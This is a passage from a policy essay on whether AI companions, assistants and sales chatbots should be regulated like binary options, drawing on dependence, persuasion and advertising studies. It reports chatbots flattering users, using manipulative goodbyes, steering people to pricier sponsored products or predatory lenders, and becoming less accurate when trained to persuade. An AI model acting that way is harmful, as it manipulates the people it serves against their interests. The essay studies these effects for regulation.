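Companies have data on far more people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two figures each represent about 1.2 million people a week.

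These are the company's own estimates, and they depend on where it drew the line between ordinary and worrying conversations. They also count people in distress regardless of the cause. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may have had them for years and may get useful help. The share of attached users is probably higher on apps built for companionship.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, used automated checks to look for signs of emotional use in more than three million conversations. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, much as a small number of gamblers account for a disproportionate share of gambling revenue. The researchers also matched 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey with the respondents' usage records.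 The heaviest users of the voice feature were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. The study shows that a company can link usage to survey responses, but it did not include spending or a measure of harm comparable to the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI).

Lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI claim that chatbots contributed to young people's suicides. These claims remain allegations unless a court or the companies' own evidence establishes them. Chat logs can be powerful evidence about a single case because they can show what the chatbot said, whether it encouraged the person or suggested getting help, and whether the company's safeguards worked. A regulator might reasonably act on such a log without statistics, as it would after one death from a faulty heater.

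An individual case can't show how often chatbots cause deaths, or that a particular person would otherwise have lived. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had ten million American users with the same risk as everyone else, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it about their plans. To find out whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use them, as the bank study did for gamblers. They would also have to account for the possibility that people in crisis seek out chatbots.

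### Who is most at risk?

Harm probably rises with use for a minority of people, but the evidence for an average effect is weak. For most adults, a few minutes a day for a few weeks seems to make little difference to well-being. Nobody has randomized how many hours real companion users spend, so a large effect among people who talk to a companion for hours is still possible. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly treats dependency and lost time with other people as documented for some groups but not yet measured as effects on whole populations.

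Findings conflict on whether loneliness makes AI companions riskier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and better well-being was strongest among the loneliest. It also cites research linking lower well-being to intensive companionship use, frequent disclosure of personal matters and weak support from other people. Lonely people may benefit most from a good substitute for company but also be harmed most if it keeps them from finding any.

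In Fang's trial, participants who had used companion apps before were more dependent on the chatbot at the end, as were those who trusted it more. These findings were exploratory and compared people who already differed. In the flattery experiments, by contrast, the effects were about as large for people with strong social ties as for people with weak ones, so sycophancy may be a smaller problem spread over many more users.

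The biggest gap in the evidence is about teenagers, because the main trials and the Character.AI survey studied adults. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and teenagers are at the center of several of the lawsuits.

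## Can AI that sells or persuades be treated as a conflict of interest?

Any harm from an AI companion probably builds up over months, but a sales agent or campaign chatbot can harm someone in one conversation by leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That effect is easier to study, because researchers can randomly decide who talks to a persuasive chatbot and then compare the two groups' choices. But good advice changes choices too, so a regulator would also have to show that the new choice was worse for the person or that the chatbot had misled them.

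### Chatbots that sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalog of about 5,500. They randomly chose a fifth of the books on offer to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and the others talked to one of five leading chatbots.

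| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

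Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chat, but instructing the chatbots to sell had a large effect. They did so partly by neglecting the alternatives, writing about 67 more words on each sponsored book and attaching caveats to the others. They rarely made outright false claims.

The labels may have helped a little. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect differences of about 10 points. The margin of error ranges from a drop of about 12 points to no drop. Even with the labels, more than half of people chose a sponsored book.

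It is less clear that the steering left anyone worse off. The researchers offered each person $1 in place of the book, and 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After people learned about the steering, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Most people preferred $1 to a book, although the catalog's average price was $7.40, so they can't have cared much which book they got. They might be harder to steer when choosing a car or a mortgage.

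The loss is easier to calculate when the sponsored product costs more. Suppose it costs $10 more than an equally good rival, and the chatbot changes the choice of 39 customers in 100, which was the gap between search and open persuasion in the book trial. The average loss, taken over all 100 customers, is then $3.90. The book trial did not test a price difference, so fewer real customers might switch.

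In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged them, without ordering them, to favor sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to poorer ones (49%). In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time. There were no human customers in these tests, and newer models may behave differently.

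*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short request to the user's message cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But few people would think to add one unless they already suspected the chatbot of favoring sponsors.

Two other trials looked at choices that could hurt people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, about 60% of those whose chatbot had a hidden aim switched to a harmful option. The paper gives two figures for the neutral chatbot, 28% and 36%, one in its results and the other in its abstract. Most people still rated the manipulative chatbots as helpful.

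Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for one fund swayed people more than written cards arguing for the same fund, and made them more likely to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health task, a chatbot without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro, and the effects varied so much by subject and country that a single average would mean little.

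### Chatbots that argue

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models. The persuasive setups moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9.

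One of their training methods closely resembles the one Chai used to prolong conversations, but its reward model picked the reply most likely to change someone's mind. Among open models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive setups, 29.7% of the chatbot's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

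The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making chatbots more persuasive. Chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and telling one model to make claims up did not make it more persuasive. So a company that trained a chatbot only to persuade could make it less truthful without intending to. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, increased persuasion by less than one point.

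Changing someone's opinion is different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of its two studies, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Much of the effect on signing came from people who already sympathized with the cause, so the chatbot was often getting them to act on views they held.

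Chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

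The effects faded. Among people contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the change in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation test, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading matters less for a sale, because the company has the money by then, and for a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election.

For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a small trial from November 2026, researchers recruited 450 people to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and another 150 to act as advisors. Neither a conversation with ChatGPT nor one with another person changed how much people chose to give. The chatbot's role was to advise, which suggests that much of the effect in other trials comes from the instruction to persuade. All of these trials also paid people to take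 part, and many people outside a study would end the conversation.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for some American users of its free tier and its cheapest paid tier. If someone asks for recipe ideas, an ad for a grocery delivery service might follow the answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

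OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it always labels them. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, it also promises not to show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s or in conversations about health, mental health or politics. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

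Google also shows ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summaries in its search results. The ads come from its existing advertising system (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026).

If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT should resemble the chatbot in the book trial that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, which had almost no effect on what people chose. But keeping the promise could become expensive. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year is only about $1 per user. Advertisers would presumably pay far more for a chatbot that argued for their products, since that nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books.

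Outsiders would also find it hard to tell if the promise failed. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI already uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages, run the auction and place the ads. That system can stay separate from the model that writes the answers. But if OpenAI trained the answering model on a signal that rose with ad revenue, the model could learn to favor advertisers without anyone telling it to.

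### The rule the SEC proposed

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tried to deal with this problem in brokerage apps. On 26 July 2023 it proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used predictive technology with investors. The rule aimed to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that harmed the investors and benefited the firm, according to a law firm's summary, Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025).

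The proposal covered any function, algorithm, model or similar process that optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investors' behavior or results. A firm would have had to:

- check each such system, including by testing it, for conflicts of interest, which meant any use of the system that took the firm's own interests into account;
- decide whether the conflict placed the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests;
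- eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect if it did.

Disclosing the conflict to customers would not have been enough.

The rule covered what a system optimizes for because a system with a harmful target can harm users even if nobody instructs it to. Suppose a brokerage app earns 50 cents on every trade and can send each user one of two notifications. Users who get an alert about a fast-moving stock make six trades a month, while users who get a suggestion to spread their money over more companies make four. A system trained to maximize revenue will learn to send the stock alert, which earns the firm $1 more per user each month, even if nobody at the firm decided to encourage trading. To comply, the firm could remove revenue from the target or adjust the system until revenue no longer determined which message users got.

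The financial industry objected that the proposed rule was too broad, and critics pointed out that its definition could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, said the proposal's broad, prescriptive burdens could discourage innovation and make it harder for firms to serve clients, according to 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Firms also argued that their existing duties were adequate. Since 2020, brokers have had to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and advisers have a broader duty of loyalty to their clients.

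The SEC had anticipated some of these arguments in its proposal, which let firms with simple tools use simple checks. It also argued that the existing duty on brokers applies to recommendations, whereas a notification or a game-like screen may encourage trading without recommending anything. It said disclosure works badly when a complex system interacts with huge numbers of people and learns how each one behaves, and the book trial later supported those doubts. The objection about breadth was stronger, because a rule that treats a spreadsheet like a self-learning notification system wastes effort. The SEC could have answered it by covering only systems that learn from customers' behavior or are instructed to increase the firm's revenue.

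The SEC never had to settle these questions, because it withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others, on 12 June 2025. Mikkelson and Occhipinto (2025), in *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers*, attribute the withdrawals to a dramatic shift away from regulation under the agency's new chair, Paul Atkins. In *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said only that it does not intend to issue final rules and would start again with a new proposal if it changed its mind. The rule therefore failed for political reasons, before anyone could see whether it worked.

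### A regulator that ran its own trial

The Ontario Securities Commission gave 2,430 people $10,000 in play money to trade stocks in a simulated app and randomly assigned some of them to versions with added engagement features. People who earned points for each trade made 39% more trades than the control group, although the points were worth almost nothing, according to *OSC study finds gamification techniques influence retail investors*. People who saw a list of the most traded stocks were 14% more likely to trade those stocks.

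The trial showed that points caused more trading, which a survey of app users could not have shown, but it did not show that anyone lost money. The regulator relied on other research for the link between frequent trading and lower returns. The trial also used play money, and people may be less careful with that than with their own.

The 2022 report suggested that regulators consider stopping apps from offering points for trades. Mondaq's *OSC Signals Concerns About Gamification of Investing* noted that no rule prohibited such techniques at the time. The Ontario Securities Commission's follow-up, *Gamification Revisited*, urged regulators to collect firms' data and firms to test how their features affected customers' behavior and results. Firms already run such tests to raise revenue, so measuring what happens to customers should take little extra work.

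A third study found that similar techniques can help investors diversify, or spread their money across investments. Four game-like features each raised diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%, according to TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator's study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour*. Such features can push people toward more trading or toward safer portfolios, depending on what the designer rewards. This supports the SEC's decision to look at what a system is optimized for, since a ban on points or badges would have stopped the useful versions too.

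### Could such a rule cover AI sales agents?

Testing an AI sales agent for a conflict of interest would be fairly easy. A regulator could give the chatbot the same request many times, with and without a sponsor, and count how often the recommendation changed. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with only simulated customers. A company would pass if sponsorship made no difference, or if the sponsored product was just as good for the customer. The regulator would need the chatbot's instructions and the names of its sponsors, and it could require the company to disclose both. Salvi and colleagues propose similar measures, including independent audits and a requirement to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals.

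Deciding which sellers the rule should cover is harder. Brokers and advisers owe their customers a duty that most sellers do not. A customer who walks into a Ford dealership expects the staff to recommend a Ford, and a chatbot on Ford's website can reasonably do the same. The SEC's approach suits an assistant that people take to be impartial, such as a general chatbot that recommends flights while earning a commission on some of them. The company could either make the recommendations neutral or present the chatbot as a salesperson.

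Existing law addresses part of this. US consumer law bans deceptive practices, and an assistant that hides a sponsorship may already break it. The EU also bans some manipulative AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Neither approach covers a chatbot that correctly labels its sponsored products and then talks people into buying them. A regulator would need a rule like the SEC's for that, because labeling doesn't remove the conflict.

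Calling something a conflict of interest does not show how much harm it does. Binary option firms also had a conflict of interest, but ESMA could calculate what each trade cost the customer. For an AI sales agent, the nearest equivalent is the extra price customers pay for products they would not otherwise have chosen. A retailer could measure this by turning the promotion off for randomly selected customers.

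### Why politics is different

The SEC's test relies on a regulator's ability to judge what is good for the customer. In investing, the regulator can compare returns and costs, but it has no such measure for a vote. To decide that a chatbot had led someone to the wrong view on immigration, a government would have to decide which view was right, and its leaders would often be candidates themselves.

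The US Supreme Court allows the government to ban misleading commercial speech, and to restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Limits on political speech face a much stricter test and usually fail. The Court also protects some false statements, and in 2012 it struck down a law against lying about having won military medals. A rule requiring campaign chatbots to be accurate would therefore be hard to defend, even though training chatbots to persuade made them less accurate. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's own output counts as speech, but a campaign that uses one to make its case is plainly speaking through it.

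Other democracies allow more restrictions on persuasion. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld that ban by nine votes to eight.

In the United States, disclosure is the most promising kind of rule for political chatbots, since the Supreme Court has upheld requirements that election advertisements name their sponsors. Voters could learn that they are talking to a machine and who paid for it. This would help people who want to avoid such conversations, but it might not do much for those who stay. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has so far not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

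## Would AI products meet the tests used against binary options?

The case for banning binary options rested on six premises: most customers lost money, the product's design caused the losses, the firm gained from them, the product had no benefits that made up for them, repeated trading made them worse, and milder measures would not have removed the cause. No kind of AI product clearly meets all six. Sales agents come closest, because they can cost customers money. For companion apps and general assistants, the evidence counts against two of the premises for most adults, and nobody has properly measured the other four.

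| Premise | Companion apps | General assistants | Sales agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users lose | Fails for most adults; unmeasured for heavy users and teenagers | Fails for most adults | Holds if the promoted product is worse or costs more |
| The design causes the loss | Design causes attachment; harm unmeasured | Flattery shifts judgment; lasting harm unmeasured | Holds |
| The company gains from the loss | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Holds if the company earns a commission |
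| No benefit makes up for it | Fails | Fails | Mostly holds, compared with neutral advice |
| Repetition makes it worse | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Probably holds, since each bad purchase adds to the loss |
| Milder measures fail | Untested | Untested | Fails, since the company could give neutral advice |

Political chatbots are persuasive systems too, but they don't fit the table, because a regulator can't say which vote counts as a loss.

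### Do most users lose?

In most countries, more than 80% of binary options accounts lost money. No study of chatbots has found harm on that scale. Even in Kirk's trial, only a minority of people showed signs of dependency. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the 21-day trial that compared Replika with word games, used measures such as loneliness and self-esteem to split the chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31 people and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable group did not report larger effects on their social lives. But the trial could easily have missed a difference between groups that small, and these people chatted for about ten minutes a day.

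A regulator does not always need to show that a product harms most of its users. Britain limited stakes on slots because of harm to a minority of players, so the evidence on chatbots rules out the argument used against binary options but not every argument for limits.

A chatbot's effect, unlike the expected loss on a binary option, cannot be calculated in advance. In the Replika trial, people who began with a stronger wish for company saw the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships with family and friends. The same app may therefore help one person and do nothing for another.

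Randomized trials have shown that warmth increases attachment and that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking, but not that either leaves people worse off. The evidence about sales agents is stronger, because the book trial showed that instructions to sell change what people choose, and a worse or more expensive choice is a measurable loss.

### The missing common unit

A binary options customer's loss was the firm's revenue, so one figure measured both the conflict of interest and the harm. A chatbot user may lose time with friends or judge a quarrel badly, but those losses are not the company's revenue. Its revenue comes from subscriptions, advertising and purchases, which satisfied users also provide.

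A regulator could try to convert the harm into money. British Treasury guidance values one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 per person per year. At that rate, a fall of 0.02 points would cost a user £260 a year, more than twice the price of a Character.AI subscription. But no trial can measure so small a fall. The margin of error in Kirk's trial was 0.05 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is about two points and we treat emotional health as life satisfaction, that margin is worth £1,300 a year in either direction, so the same data could imply a large loss or a large gain.

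The benefits of AI products make their net harm even harder to calculate. In an experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people who had just talked to an AI companion scored 25.6 on loneliness, compared with 36.9 for a control group, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, so an earlier question could not have prompted people to report an improvement. ESMA could add up winning and losing accounts, but there is no obvious way to subtract one user's relief from another user's dependence.

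For general assistants, the evidence that companies gain from harm is indirect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, which reported that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to increase interaction and found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. Even if the investigation is right, it doesn't show that those users brought in more revenue than others.

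A sales agent does at least gain money, though not necessarily as much as the customer loses. Suppose a chatbot earns a $3 commission by persuading someone to buy a product that costs $10 more than an equally good rival. The customer loses $10, of which the chatbot company gets $3 and the seller and its suppliers share the rest.

### Benefits, repetition and milder measures

ESMA could argue that binary options had no benefit that made up for the expected loss. That argument doesn't hold for companion apps or general assistants as a whole, but it may hold for particular features. A lonely person may get comfort from a companion that remembers their day, but it is hard to see what they get from Linky's slot-machine mini-games or from a chatbot that hints at one more secret whenever they try to leave. A regulator could restrict such features and leave the rest of the product on sale, as ESMA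 did with CFDs.

The evidence on repeated use is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use had nearly twice the odds of still using chatbots a year later. They also later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more. This suggests that heavy use sustains itself, but people also lose interest. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano also describe an older study in which 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and liked it less and told it less over time.

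Another binary options trade always increased the expected loss, but another hour with a chatbot may harm the user, help them or make no difference. To find out which, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of chatbot use.

ESMA rejected milder measures because a smaller bet still had bad odds. Nobody has shown that milder measures fail for chatbots, but there are good reasons to doubt that warnings would be enough. Rauh and colleagues argue that telling users once that they are talking to an AI is not enough when companion apps are designed to encourage long, frequent and intimate use. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) objects that warnings rely on users choosing to stop once they know the risks, while the apps use emotional appeals to keep them there. Neither objection applies to removing a feature. Agarwal and colleagues suggest varying the rules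 by the chatbot's role, with stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic partners. But in their own data, disruption to people's lives came up more often with chatbots that acted as coaches or guardians.

Banning an AI companion would also have a downside that the binary options ban didn't have, because users may feel that they have lost a friend rather than just the chance to make a bad bet. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* treats the distress users feel when a platform removes their companion as a harm in its own right. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects probably differ with the design and circumstances of the disruption. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines a regulatory change in China, around the time of which several large companies reportedly withdrew their custom chatbot services.

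### What could replace the account loss rate?

The loss rate was a good regulatory measure because all firms could calculate it the same way from their own records. ESMA required each CFD firm to calculate, every three months, the percentage of its retail accounts that had lost money over the previous year. At least three measures could serve as an AI equivalent.

A regulator could measure the share of revenue that comes from dependent users, which would directly test whether a company profits from dependence. But the share can fall without anyone becoming less dependent. If dependent users supply $30 of every $100 in revenue and the company doubles what it earns from everyone else, the dependent users' share drops to about 18%. The measure also can't show whether the app made people dependent or attracted people who already had trouble.

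It could measure the share of users who want to use the product less but don't. A survey would ask users whether they want to cut down, and the company's records would show whether they had done so three months later. If 200 of 1,000 users want to cut down and 150 of them have not, the rate is 15%. I expect many companies would dislike this measure, but it is based on the users' own standard and doesn't require a diagnosis.

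However, many people want to eat less sugar or watch less television and never do, so the 15% means little unless a regulator has the same figure for other apps, including harmless ones. Some people may also have only a mild wish to use a chatbot less, and give it up because they enjoy the chatbot.

The third candidate is **the gap in well-being between users who get an engagement feature and a randomly chosen group who don't**. This comparison can show that a feature causes harm, which the other two candidates can't. It would miss harm the product causes regardless of the feature, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict a feature needs to know what that feature does.

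### Why screening users would go wrong

The revenue measure requires identifying dependent users, as does any rule that companies find and protect them. Screening by questionnaire produces errors, which matter a great deal when dependence is rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app has 100,000 users and 2% of them are dependent. A questionnaire catches 80% of the dependent users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

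| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Not dependent | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

The questionnaire flags 11,400 people, and only 14% of them are dependent. A rule that locked out flagged users or capped their time would restrict 9,800 people who aren't dependent along with 1,600 who are, and it would still miss 400 dependent users.

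That is a strong reason not to attach serious consequences to a screening result, but a much weaker objection to a mild response, such as showing flagged users how many hours they have spent or offering to switch off notifications. The company could also give flagged users a second check. If that check were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 2,260 people would remain flagged, 57% of them dependent. But the two checks together would miss 720 dependent users. In practice the errors would be related, because someone who hides a problem once will probably hide it again.

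The same mistakes would distort the revenue measure. If dependent users each spent $20 a month and everyone else spent $1, the group flagged by the questionnaire would spend an average of $3.67, making dependent users' spending look much lower than it is.

A regulator could correct for the errors if it knew how common they were. It would subtract the 10% false-flag rate from the 11.4% of users flagged, then divide by the difference between the 80% detection rate and the 10% false-flag rate, which gives the true figure of 2%. But if the false-flag rate is actually 11% and the regulator assumes 10%, the same calculation gives 3.4%. Researchers don't yet agree on a scale for dependence on chatbots, let alone on its error rates.

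Randomly assigning users to two groups reduces this problem, because the questionnaire should make the same kinds of mistakes in both. If a feature raises true dependence from 2% to 3%, the share of users flagged rises from 11.4% to 12.1%. That increase is smaller than the real one, but a regulator can see that the feature caused it without knowing which flagged users are dependent.

### How a regulator could order the test

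AI companies already have most of what they would need to measure how their products affect users. OpenAI tests ChatGPT updates on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how they use the product. After its sycophantic update in April 2025, OpenAI admitted that these tests lacked the right signals to reveal the problem. A regulator would mainly have to add measures of outcomes that matter to users.

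The test could work as follows:

- The regulator names the feature, such as free daily currency or chatbots that hint at something more when users say goodbye.
- The company randomly assigns 80,000 new accounts, half with the feature and half without it, and keeps them that way for six months.
- An independent survey firm asks both groups the same questions at the start and the end, covering loneliness, time with other people and whether they want to use the app less.
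- The company hands over each account's use and spending.
- The regulator compares everyone in the two original groups, including people who quit the app, and publishes the result whichever way it comes out.

The regulator would need answers from about 33,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 11.4% to 12.1%. The main trials of warm or companion-like chatbots had about 2,000 people or fewer in total. A popular app could enroll enough new users quickly, but getting most of them to answer a survey six months later would be difficult and probably expensive.

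Suppose the feature earns the company an extra 40 cents per user per month and raises the share of users who are dependent from 2% to 3%. For every 100 users, the company makes $40 more a month and one more person becomes dependent. Dollars and dependence are still measured in different units, but the regulator now knows that the same design decision caused both the profit and the harm. If revenue had risen and users had been no worse off, the company would have a good defense.

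Allcott, Gentzkow and other academics ran a similar experiment with Meta's help, testing the effect of quitting Facebook or Instagram for five weeks before the 2020 US election (*Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, 2025). Quitting modestly improved people's emotional state, by about as much as if 4% of them had gone from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". They spent much of the time they saved on other apps. The experiment could not show how quitting would affect minors, what its effects would be over a longer period, or what would happen if everybody quit together. A test of one chatbot feature would have the same limits.

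Meta's handling of a 2020 experiment shows why the regulator should control publication. Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study* describes court documents about the experiment, in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the findings. According to Firstpost, a company spokesman replied that the study showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. That is a fair criticism of any experiment in which people know they have quit, but it is much weaker if new users get a version of the app without one feature and don't know that anything is missing.

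Britain already has a power of this kind. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can require a company to produce information by changing its usual conduct for some or all of its users or by running a specified test. It can also require the company to collect data it would not otherwise collect. The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* gives field trials of algorithms as an example. Before ordering a test, the CMA considers whether it would produce important evidence, whether the company could run it reliably and whether the cost is proportionate. It also expects to discuss a draft with the company.

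Amazon called these powers "unprecedented" when the CMA consulted on them. The powers exist to protect competition, so a regulator that wanted to study emotional dependence would need a new law. European researchers have a weaker option. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists the results of companies' randomized tests among the data that approved researchers can request. It covers only very large platforms and search engines, and researchers can't use it to make a company run a new test.

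The test has three other problems. First, features that are harmless separately may be harmful together. OpenAI thought this might have happened with its sycophantic update, since each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The regulator should also test bundles of features. Second, very rare harms, such as suicides, would probably not show up even among 80,000 people. Third, participants need protection while the test runs. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) warns that harmful reliance can form quickly in such studies, and recommends real-time alerts for researchers and a chatbot that can steer participants toward stopping. Removing a suspect feature is easier to justify ethically than adding one, but half the participants would still be using it.

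### Objections to the comparison

I think the best objection to restricting companion apps is that adults should be free to choose how to spend their time. Regulators could override customers' choices on binary options partly because the customers seemed to misjudge their chances. A person who talks to a companion every evening and likes it has not obviously made a mistake. But the objection is weaker for features that make leaving awkward. People don't choose an app for those features, and removing them still lets people talk for as long as they like. The objection is also weaker for people who have tried to cut down and failed, because their continued use is a poor example of free choice.

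**AI companions can meet a real need for lonely people.** TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* quotes a therapist on China's restrictions on companions. The evidence of short-term relief supports her, and many users have no friend to talk to instead. This is a good reason not to ban companions for adults, but it does not justify random card draws. Warmth is harder to regulate, because a regulator could not remove the attachment it causes without removing some of what users came for.

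**One objection is that this is another moral panic.** In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a rush to protect children. She counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns against an "addiction" narrative and against scapegoating sycophancy. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally prefers light regulation, but her concern is reasonable. The World Happiness Report (2026) also warns that policies based on overstated evidence can do unintended harm.

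We can't learn from past panics whether this one is justified, but we might from an experiment. Ambrose herself wants more research and accepts that recent deaths show a clear need for effective rules for children. She seems too quick to dismiss sycophancy, one of the few suspected harms that researchers have tested by random assignment. They found that it changed people's judgment.

Ambrose objects that rules borrowed from social media won't fit AI products, and the objection applies at least as well to rules borrowed from gambling. A time limit that takes an hour off slot machine play saves the player money on average, but the same limit on a chatbot might save someone from a harmful habit or stop them finishing a novel. Gambling regulators' methods of collecting evidence carry over better than their limits do, since linking company records to surveys doesn't depend on what the harm is.

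Companies will probably game any metric, much as Australian CFD firms appear to have reclassified retail clients as wholesale ones. An AI company could survey users just after a cheerful conversation, relabel its companion as an assistant, or replace the feature under test with a similar one under another name. The regulator can make this harder by choosing the sample and the date, counting people who have left, and defining a feature by its effect on users. It should also use several measures, because a company that lowers its revenue share by attracting ordinary users would still have to explain why so many people can't cut down.

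### How much proof is fair to demand?

ESMA banned binary options on the basis of a model and unaudited records, without a randomized trial. If that evidence was enough, waiting for perfect evidence about chatbots seems unfair.

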